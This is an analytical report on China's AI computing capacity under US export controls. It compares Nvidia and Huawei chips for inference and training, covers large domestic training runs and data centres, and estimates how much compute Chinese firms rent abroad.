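| Chip | H100s by arithmetic speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Measured by memory bandwidth, China's stock looks far larger, while a stock of B200s looks about the same size. So China is closer to the United States in its capacity to run models than in its capacity to train them. The 2023 rule left memory bandwidth unrestricted. In *Ban the H20*, Somala criticised the whole policy for focusing on training hardware and overlooking inference.

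Memory bandwidth can also overstate a chip's performance. The Ascend 910C's rated bandwidth is almost as high as the H100's, but the chip reportedly reaches only 60% of the H100's performance. That implies a loss of more than a third of the performance its bandwidth suggests, probably because of its software and the links between its two dies and between chips.

### Second-hand and workstation cards

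Some inference runs on data-centre chips that are several years old. In August 2025, Notebookcheck's *China’s AI boom runs on refurbished Nvidia GPUs as export limits bite* reported that Chinese firms were filling inference clusters with refurbished A100s and used H100s, partly because new Chinese data-security rules had complicated purchases of the H20. An A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at about 2 terabytes a second. It could generate up to 29 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, several times faster than most people read. Notebookcheck said the A100 was still good for chatbots and recommendation engines.

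Most of the used H100s were presumably smuggled. Notebookcheck reports that many buyers preferred a used H100 to a new H20, which would be a sensible choice for a company that serves large batches of short requests. Chips sold second-hand are therefore not necessarily less advanced.

The other substitute is workstation cards, which Nvidia designs for powerful desktop computers. US rules do not restrict those with a TPP below 4,800. Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation GPUs to fill gaps in their compute, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Moneycontrol reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent acquired cards including the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000, which it describes as suited to simpler workloads.

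Demand for the 6000D was weak when it came out in 2025, and there are three explanations for this:

- Companies were holding out for something better from Washington, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.
- They thought it cost too much for what it did, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, a Korean report.
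- Chinese regulators banned purchases of it, according to IFP.

The explanations are compatible, but a ban makes it hard to learn much from low sales. Later events are more informative. 권 writes that Nvidia discontinued the 6000D and the chip's price in China doubled as companies gave up waiting for better chips and ran short of compute.

They then turned to its successor, the RTX Pro 5500, whose performance is similar. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million and plan to use them mainly for inference. Total Chinese orders had passed six million by October, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. By early December Chinese orders had passed ten million, according to 정's *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026).

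These orders probably exaggerate what the companies need. Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had ordered, and a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. For the three largest buyers, 5% to 10% would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. A November Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gave a lower share. Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed a smaller planned purchase of 20,000 cards in October and warned that deliveries might be late or incomplete.

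### Inference on Chinese chips

Chinese AI companies rarely publish which chips serve their users, but they have to tell job applicants what hardware they will work on. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) reviewed the vacancies that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba were advertising in June 2026. Their best guess was that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

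In one job posting, ByteDance sought an engineer to improve its main inference system using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and another Nvidia software library. This is good evidence that ByteDance still served its models on Nvidia chips. But in a second posting, it gave priority to applicants who had worked with Chinese chips, either Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon's.

Job postings cannot show how much of the work runs on each kind of chip, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They are also ambiguous evidence of how well a chip performs. A company may advertise for Ascend specialists because it is moving a lot of work to Ascend chips, or because it is having trouble with the ones it has.

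Zhipu has given a firmer figure. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu tested entirely on Chinese chips before releasing it in August, ran on a cluster of 100,000 of them and processed 62 trillion tokens. That is far beyond a laboratory demonstration, but the figure comes from the company, through a state newspaper, and does not show what the tokens cost or how long users waited for them. The model may also be a small one, since developers tend to use the name "Flash" for their smaller, faster models.

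### What weaker chips cost

A company that runs finished models on weaker chips needs more of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs can do about as much arithmetic as 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a ratio of roughly three to one. The ratio is a little better for generating answers, at 2.5 to one, because a Blackwell B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from memory and a 910C reads 3.2. Tech Buzz China also considers Huawei more competitive in this kind of inference than in training.

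Needing three chips instead of one is not a problem if each costs a third as much. This was roughly the case until Huawei raised its prices in 2026. Epoch AI found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price.

More chips also need more servers, cables and electricity. 정 notes that linking large numbers of workstation cards raises power use and running costs. Jensen Huang dismissed this concern in an interview quoted by ChinaTalk, saying that "energy's free". Cheap power would help Chinese operators, but it would not lower the price of servers and cables.

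Weak chips also lose time exchanging data. A model that fits on one strong chip may need three weak ones, which have to swap partial results for every token. Chips exchange data more slowly than they read their own memory. Eight B200s, for example, together read their own memory at 64 terabytes a second but exchange data with each other at only 14.4, according to ChinaTalk. An operator can fairly easily serve more users by adding weak chips to run more copies of the model. Speeding up each user's answer is harder, because it requires more chips to work on the same copy.

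This delay hardly matters to someone reading a chatbot's reply, but it matters more for an agent, which may write thousands of unread tokens before taking its next step.

A company that switches to Ascend or Cambricon chips also has to redo part of the work it did to adapt its software to CUDA. According to Chen, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said that relatively closed chip designs and software made it expensive to move models between platforms.

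Chinese chipmakers now try to do more of the work of adapting models in advance. When the AI company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November 2026, more than ten chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day. Each had to separately tune the basic calculations, memory use and division of work between chips. If the name refers to nine billion parameters, the model takes up only 9 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so it would fit on a single card. Adapting a model that has to run across dozens of chips takes much more work.

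A large company can spread the cost of adaptation over billions of requests. For a small company, that cost may exceed the savings on hardware, which is a reason to rent from a cloud company that has already done the work.

### When there are too few of them

Even when weaker chips are good enough for inference, a company has to get enough of them, and the number it needs has risen steeply. An H20 needs at least nine seconds to generate a 500-token answer with the 70-billion-parameter model. If a reasoning model generates 20,000 tokens before it replies, the same chip needs almost six minutes. A company whose customers switched to the reasoning model would need 40 times as many H20s to serve the same number of requests.

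Agents such as OpenClaw raise token use by tens or hundreds of times, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's daily token count grew nearly fourfold in the six months to June 2026, while Huawei's chip output is on course to less than double over the whole year. Each token now takes less computing power to process, so the two growth rates are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

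The models are growing too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens at a time. At 8 bits per parameter, a company would need 30 H20s or 22 Ascend 910Cs to hold one copy in memory, and more to hold users' conversations.

Chinese companies were short of inference compute well before agents became popular. In June 2024, Lim reported that the video platform Kuaishou had limited how many people could try its video generator, Kling, and that Moonshot was warning its chatbot users about insufficient compute at busy times. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling business customers with heavy needs to wait in line.

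The H20 had been on sale in China for about four months by then, but Lim noted that Chinese companies were reportedly not keen on Nvidia's weakened chips. They later bought 1.5 million H20s. Buying some of those earlier might have eased the shortage, so the shortage was partly a result of their own choices.

The shortages returned on a larger scale in 2026. Zhipu raised prices for new subscribers to its coding service by at least 30% in February, citing a rapid increase in users (Reuters, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, 2026). By April, according to Caixin Global, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu were all struggling with outages, rationing or price rises because they lacked compute.

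In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3. It said requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were nearing its capacity limit (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). Moonshot reserved its compute for existing subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the suspension to China's wider difficulty in obtaining AI chips.

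But American companies were also rationing computing power. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. A queue for a Chinese chatbot is therefore weak evidence that export controls are constraining its developer, and a surge in demand like Kimi K3's could have overwhelmed a company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

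The controls change how a company can respond. Anthropic can order the newest Nvidia chips and wait for delivery, but Moonshot can't import them, so it has to rent compute, find Chinese chips or use workstation cards, all of which are in short supply. Production, rather than any US rule, limits how many RTX Pro 5500s Nvidia can sell, and two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its factory capacity in 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres.

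Chinese customers rushed to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a desktop card, only after most of the H200s they had ordered failed to arrive. By the end of 2025, they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The H200 processes prompts as fast as an H100 and can generate answers 20% faster than an H20, so it is the better chip for both phases.

Huawei cannot yet supply enough AI chips to meet demand in China. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company was restricting sales of the chips abroad because it was struggling to meet that demand, according to 정.

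## Training large models on weaker chips

Training is a single job for the whole cluster, so a delay on one chip holds up the rest. Slow links, faulty machines and immature software therefore do more damage in training than in inference, where each request is a separate job and a company can serve its users with many weak chips.

### What a training run demands

A short formula gives the approximate amount of arithmetic:

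total operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction, as in inference, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, this estimate counts only the parameters active for each token. It omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the text before it, so it underestimates the computation needed to train on very long texts.

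How long a training run takes depends on the number of chips and the speed each one sustains. That speed is always well below the peak on the data sheet, because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory, for results from other chips, or for a broken machine to restart. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work.

### DeepSeek V3 as a yardstick

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is a convenient example because the company published the numbers needed for the formula. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about ten billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 327 trillion operations a second. That is 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice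 as high, so 33% somewhat overstates how much of the chips' capacity it used. At that speed, 2,000 H800s would have finished in 58 days.

Training DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure covers only the chip time for training the final model, though many commentators took V3's efficiency as evidence that the export controls had failed. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers.

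V3 is also weaker evidence about training on weak chips than it seems, because the H800 is inferior to the H100 only in having slower links to other chips. CSIS reports that the officials behind the 2022 rule expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and thought a new chip for China would take years to develop. They did not know that Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into the A800 by blowing fuses to slow its links. The H800 needed only a little redesign. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China more than a year before V3 appeared, but DeepSeek could keep using the ones it had.

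DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s, because disclosing them would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. But CSIS relays analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of V3's design choices particularly suit chips with slow links. DeepSeek therefore probably did train V3 on H800s, though it may have used other chips for other work.

### A run 30 times as large

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek's V3 took. The figure became shorthand for frontier training. Tech Buzz China considers any fixed threshold misleading because newer designs get more from the same compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations is still useful for comparing chips.

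To finish such a run in 90 days, a cluster has to sustain 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The table shows how many chips that takes if each one reaches 33% of its 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's H800s did.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Sustained at 33% | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 827 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 327 | 39,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 249 | 52,000 |
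| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 49 | 263,000 |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the peaks for the B300 and the 910C. Using 33% for every chip favors Huawei because the H800s reached that figure with the help of 8-bit arithmetic and, according to Tech Buzz China, the 910C does not support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains. Huawei reported about 30% for a well-tuned run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Using that figure instead would raise the number of 910Cs to 57,000.

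China has enough of these chips for the run, which by ChinaTalk's counts would occupy 8% of the country's 910Cs, or 18% of its H20s, for three months. A developer that could get only half that many chips could train for six months instead. Weaker chips make a large run slower and more expensive, but they don't set a maximum size for a model.

In practice, a developer is limited by how many chips it can put in one place and how long it can wait. Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a project's compute, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial models and later stages of training. At a fifth, a project with a final run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 64,000 910Cs for a whole year.

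Tencent may have shown that a company can train a good model on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argued that Tencent had used them to train Hunyuan-Large, one of the best openly published models at the time, and called hardware controls futile. The documentation Tencent published with the model mentions the H20. Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in the code, which uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia chips have supported only since the A100 generation, and a data-transfer feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips.

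These clues fit the H20, but also the A100 and H100, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot narrow the choice further from the code. Their claim therefore depends on Tencent's word, and a Chinese company has a reason to name a chip it could buy legally. The claim is still plausible. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters. If Tencent had trained it on as many tokens as V3, the run would have taken about 12,000 H20s for 90 days, which is within reach of a company that size.

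The claim that the controls are "futile" is harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, but its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed nearly seven H20s to replace each H100, so the controls would have made the training run far more expensive even though they did not prevent it.

### Where the simple arithmetic breaks down

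In the table, 263,000 chips do 263,000 times the work of one, but in real clusters each chip gets less done as the cluster grows. Developers can't increase the amount of text in each training step indefinitely, so adding chips eventually leaves each one with less to calculate per step. Exchanging results still takes about as long, so the chips spend more of their time waiting. The H20 is partly protected because its links are fast and its arithmetic is slow, so transfers can finish while it is still calculating. The 910C calculates faster than the H20, but its links are slower than those of Nvidia's best chips. Blablová and Rahman give 540 gigabytes a second for the 910C and 900 for the H100.

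More chips also mean more breakdowns. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and cabling, fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 8,192 chips would then have a failure about every five hours, a cluster of 52,000 every 51 minutes, and a cluster of 263,000 every ten minutes. A failure often stops the whole run, which then has to restart from a saved copy. If each recovery took three hours, the smallest cluster would lose 36% of its time and the other two would get very little done.

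China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Its team says it cut recovery time after failures from three hours to minutes and kept the cluster available more than 96% of the time, according to a report on the Chinese technology news site 量子位, *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team compared this with about 90% for the roughly 16,000 Nvidia chips that trained an earlier version of Meta's Llama.

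Software can matter as much as hardware. China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), describes tests on 1,024 Ascend chips in which engineers cut the time per training step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5, so the same chips could do nearly 50% more training in the same time. One change saved 9% of the step time. Several chips had been doing the same calculation, though each used only a small part of the result, so the engineers had one chip do it and send each of the others the part it needed.

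Other software problems are harder to find. 量子位 reports that China Telecom is training a model with a trillion parameters, which at one point had a lower training error than the smaller model but did worse on tests. The team traced the fault to its training and inference software, which produced numbers that differed in the second decimal place. These differences had not harmed the smaller model. The engineers had to go through the larger model part by part until the two programs agreed to within 0.00000008.

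Tech Buzz China has tried to estimate the combined effect of links, failures and software. On paper, the B300 is 3.3 times as fast as the 910C at 16 bits. In actual training, Tech Buzz China thinks each B300 in Nvidia's GB300 systems does eight to ten times as much work as a Huawei 910C or the newer 950DT. It calculates that a run as large as the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 90 days on about 27,000 950DTs. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about four times larger, so it would need 113,000 to finish in the same time. That is more than twice the number of 910Cs in the table, and over a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

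A 950DT costs about $37,000 and a B300 about $40,000. If a B300 does eight to ten times as much training as a 950DT, a Chinese developer using 950DTs would pay seven to nine times as much for chips as an American developer using B300s to complete the same run in the same time. The Chinese developer would also need more servers and cables.

China Telecom reported better results. Its team said that its 910Cs started at 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same rated computing power and reached 93% after tuning. At 93%, the 52,000 in the table would be nearly right. But the team gave that figure in a promotional livestream, and 量子位 does not explain which Nvidia run the comparison used. Tech Buzz China's ratio is also an estimate, from a model with many assumptions. China Telecom has been training models on Ascend chips for several generations, so a company making its first attempt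 would probably do worse.

### The cost of switching software

Most Chinese labs would be training a large model on Huawei chips for the first time. Blablová and Rahman note that Huawei introduced CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, 12 years after CUDA came out, and that developers often complain about its crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help convert their training code.

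*Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives one researcher's estimate that moving to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. Developers can change the code of a well-known open model such as DeepSeek's and use what others have already done, so a few of them may need only several extra weeks. A difficult case could take about ten engineers more than half a year.

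Ten engineers cost very little compared with tens of thousands of chips, so the delay is probably a bigger problem than the expense. A lab that spends six months converting its software may fall a model generation behind its competitors, and its researchers cannot run many experiments in the meantime. Labs therefore have a reason to keep using Nvidia chips for as long as they can get any, even if Huawei's hardware is adequate. The 50% figure is uncertain because it is one person's estimate, reported secondhand.

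### Getting more from the same compute

Chinese developers have become good at reducing the computing a model needs. The largest saving comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. LongCat-2.0, built by the food-delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. Tech Buzz China calculates that training it took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and would have taken 33 times as many if every parameter had been active.

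The method reduces only the amount of arithmetic. It adds to the traffic between chips, which have to send each token to whichever chips hold the right experts. The H20's fast links suit this, but making the method efficient on the H800 took more work.

Using fewer bits per number speeds up both training and inference, and it reduces the time needed to send numbers between chips. In training, however, rounding errors can build up and spoil the result. Huawei's 950 series supports the 8-bit format that the 910C lacks, which makes up for some of its lower speed at 16 bits.

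Developers can also reduce waiting by transferring data while the chips calculate. China Telecom's cluster has fast links within each group of chips, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD, and slower links between groups. The engineers gave each group a complete copy of the model's parameters, divided among its chips. While a chip calculates one layer of the model, the fast links collect the parameters for the next, and the slower links carry only the combined adjustments. The engineers also dropped a scheme in which some chips had to wait for others to finish earlier layers. Together, these changes reduced the time per training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose layers leave more time for transfers to overlap with calculation.

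American companies also use such methods. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained its own mixture-of-experts model on its GB200 chips, spreading the experts across 128 chips at a time. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods without publishing them, and quickly began adapting the rest. CSIS also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that companies put all such savings into training smarter models.

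If a technique doubles what every lab can do with its chips, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Methods for coping with slow links between chips do narrow the gap, because they are worth less to a lab whose links are fast. But DeepSeek publishes its methods and the leading American labs mostly don't, so the exchange of ideas probably favours the Americans.

MiniMax's experience suggests that using computing power more efficiently does not end a shortage of it. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December 2026 that it had redesigned its M4 model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and had raised its overall efficiency 55-fold in two months. Yan nevertheless gave M4 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

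### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

In pre-training, a model learns to continue any passage by training on a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many sample answers to each problem.

Generating the samples is inference, and Tech Buzz China notes that it takes most of the time. Each sample can come from a separate copy of the model, so the chips generating them do not have to exchange results at every step. A developer can therefore generate samples on chips with good memory bandwidth and keep its fastest chips for adjusting the parameters.

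Suppose a lab has 10,000 H800s and spends 80% of the chips' time generating answers for reinforcement learning. If it moves that work to H20s, it can use all 10,000 H800s to update the model's parameters and do five times as much reinforcement learning. Generating enough answers would then take the equivalent of 40,000 H800s. If memory bandwidth is the limit, about 33,500 H20s can do this. Chinese firms bought 1.5 million H20s.

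Dividing the work means the lab has to keep sending new parameters to the chips that write answers, and an agent's task may take so long that the parameters change before it ends. When that happens, China Telecom's system pauses the task, loads the new parameters and continues from the same point, recording which version produced each part. It also starts more tasks than it needs, so that a few slow ones do not leave chips idle.

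Adjusting the parameters remains the harder part for Chinese chips, but Shenzhen's city government announced in June 2026 that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) gives the utilisation as more than 30%. At 30%, the cluster would need about 170 days for a run as large as V3's, so the project is better evidence that the software works than that China can train models on a large scale.

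### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Training on Chinese hardware was rare until recently. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFlytek released in January 2024.

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported on 17 June 2026 that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that month that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. But on 30 June, Meituan released the full LongCat-2.0, which *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (Trivium China, 2026) called the largest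 model to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips.

The table compares three recent models. The operation counts for Spark-X2.6 and Xing4.1-Preview could be far from the true values because they are based on the assumption that the developers used 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did.

| Model | Developer and date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
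| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek, October 2026 | 293 billion | 30 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom, November 2026 | 285 billion | 17 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much computing as V3, or about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. The other two probably used an amount closer to V3's. The details for Spark-X2.6 come from *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026), a state newspaper's report on iFlytek's launch event. The claim that the model relies entirely on Chinese computing is iFlytek's own.

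Meituan said it had trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the chip. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, reports that many Chinese commentators concluded it was the Ascend 910C, partly because of a clue that each processor die had 64 gigabytes of memory. Tech Buzz China suggests the older 910B instead. It rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800. But the 910C has two dies, so if Meituan counted each die as a chip, both clues would fit 25,000 910Cs.

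The published figures allow a rough estimate of how efficiently Meituan used its chips. If it used 910Bs at 30% utilisation, the run would have taken about one million chip-days. Tech Buzz China raises this to 1.7 million, or 34 days on 50,000 chips, to allow for failures, restarts and communication delays. In *LongCat-2.0*, its description of the model, Meituan mentions "millions of accelerator-days". At two million, each chip would have averaged about 16% of its peak over the whole run, roughly half what DeepSeek got from its H800s at 16 bits.

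Meituan also reports that training never went so wrong that it had to return to an earlier saved copy, which is impressive for a cluster of that size if accurate. The finished model is good but not among the best. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it beat GPT-5.5 on two programming tests but fell short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Tech Buzz China, using third-party tests, places it around the level of Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

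DeepSeek has more experience than most firms in working with limited hardware, but it still seems reluctant to pre-train on Huawei's chips. Reuters reported that it had used Ascends for part of V4's training, but not which part. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, six times as many as Tech Buzz China estimates it would take to complete a training run like Kimi K3's in 90 days. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the company would use them for inference and had no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). DeepSeek may need all of that capacity to serve its users. But if the 950DT were as good for training as Nvidia's chips, the company would have little reason to keep training and inference on separate chips.

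### Horinger and the largest American data centre

A developer needs its training chips close together, and the US is far ahead of China in the computing capacity it has at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite images and company disclosures. The data centre opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and had reached 81,000 by August 2026. Its chips are probably all Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Its August capacity was 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI considers the largest AI data centre in the world.

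Horinger is still big enough for a very large training run. If all its chips worked as one cluster at V3's utilisation, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in 44 days. At the lower efficiency that Tech Buzz China's estimates imply, they would take about 95 days. Both figures are optimistic, because the buildings are in two separate zones and Huawei may have other uses for them. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would need three days at V3's utilisation.

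A lab with that much capacity can try many more ideas at full scale and can tolerate a failed run. A lab at Horinger running at the lower efficiency might get three or four attempts a year, with no chips left for anything else.

The difference in size is likely to grow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. If the largest centre's capacity keeps growing at the same pace until then, Horinger will have about 3% of it. DeepSeek plans another Chinese site with roughly Horinger's present computing power, but doesn't intend to train there.

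## Renting advanced chips in other countries

Instead of training its models at a site like Horinger, a Chinese developer can rent Nvidia's best chips in another country, an arrangement known as remote access. A company in Malaysia or Japan, for example, lawfully buys the chips and installs them in its own data centre. The Chinese customer uploads its program and data over the internet, runs the job and downloads the trained model. The model is a file, so the customer can then run it on whatever hardware it has in China.

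The United States had already closed a more obvious route, which was for a Chinese company to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one located outside China. But a Malaysian operator with no Chinese owner could buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

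The bureau could have narrowed the gap earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, suggests it did not because rentals kept Chinese customers paying for American technology and might let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing. Waiting also let the government keep a ban in reserve as a threat, which it could use only once. Supporters of a ban replied that it made no sense to forbid selling a chip while letting anyone rent its computing power.

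### How much Chinese firms rent

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) includes about one million that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk calls this part of its estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigned a size range to each foreign cluster it knew of, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. A simulation that drew values from these ranges gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e.

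Kok and colleagues report two other estimates, one from Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, and one from IFP. Chan adds IFP's estimate of the share of Chinese compute.

| Estimate | Date it applies to | Compute rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | early 2026 | 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| Hutong Research | November 2026 | about 30% of what Chinese firms can use |
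| IFP, projection | end of 2026 | about 1 million H100e |
| IFP, projection | end of 2027 | 2.8 million H100e, or roughly a third of China's compute |

ChinaTalk thought Chinese firms already had one million in early 2026, while IFP expected them to reach one million by the end of the year. IFP probably started from a lower figure, since renting grew quickly during this period.

The amount of rented compute implied by Hutong's 30% share depends on how much compute is inside China. Using ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for domestic compute, 30% of the combined domestic and rented total would be about 770,000 H100e. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 production to the domestic stock would raise the rented amount to about 1.15 million. Both figures are within ChinaTalk's range, so the two estimates are broadly consistent.

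IFP's figures for 2027 are harder to reconcile with the other figures. If 2.8 million H100e is a third of the total, Chinese firms would have another 5.6 million in China, three times ChinaTalk's estimate for early 2026. IFP may have expected large imports of the H200, or the two figures may come from different scenarios. IFP also made its projection before the November 2026 rule, which may now prevent the projected growth.

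These estimates can't be improved much without information from the cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. It has even less information about the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, though it has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity.

Rented chips matter more for training than any of these shares suggest, because most of the compute inside China is in Chinese chips or H20s. ChinaTalk's figures imply that only about 670,000 H100e of it is in advanced foreign chips, including smuggled ones. If the million H100e abroad are all advanced chips, they make up 60% of the advanced foreign compute that Chinese firms can use.

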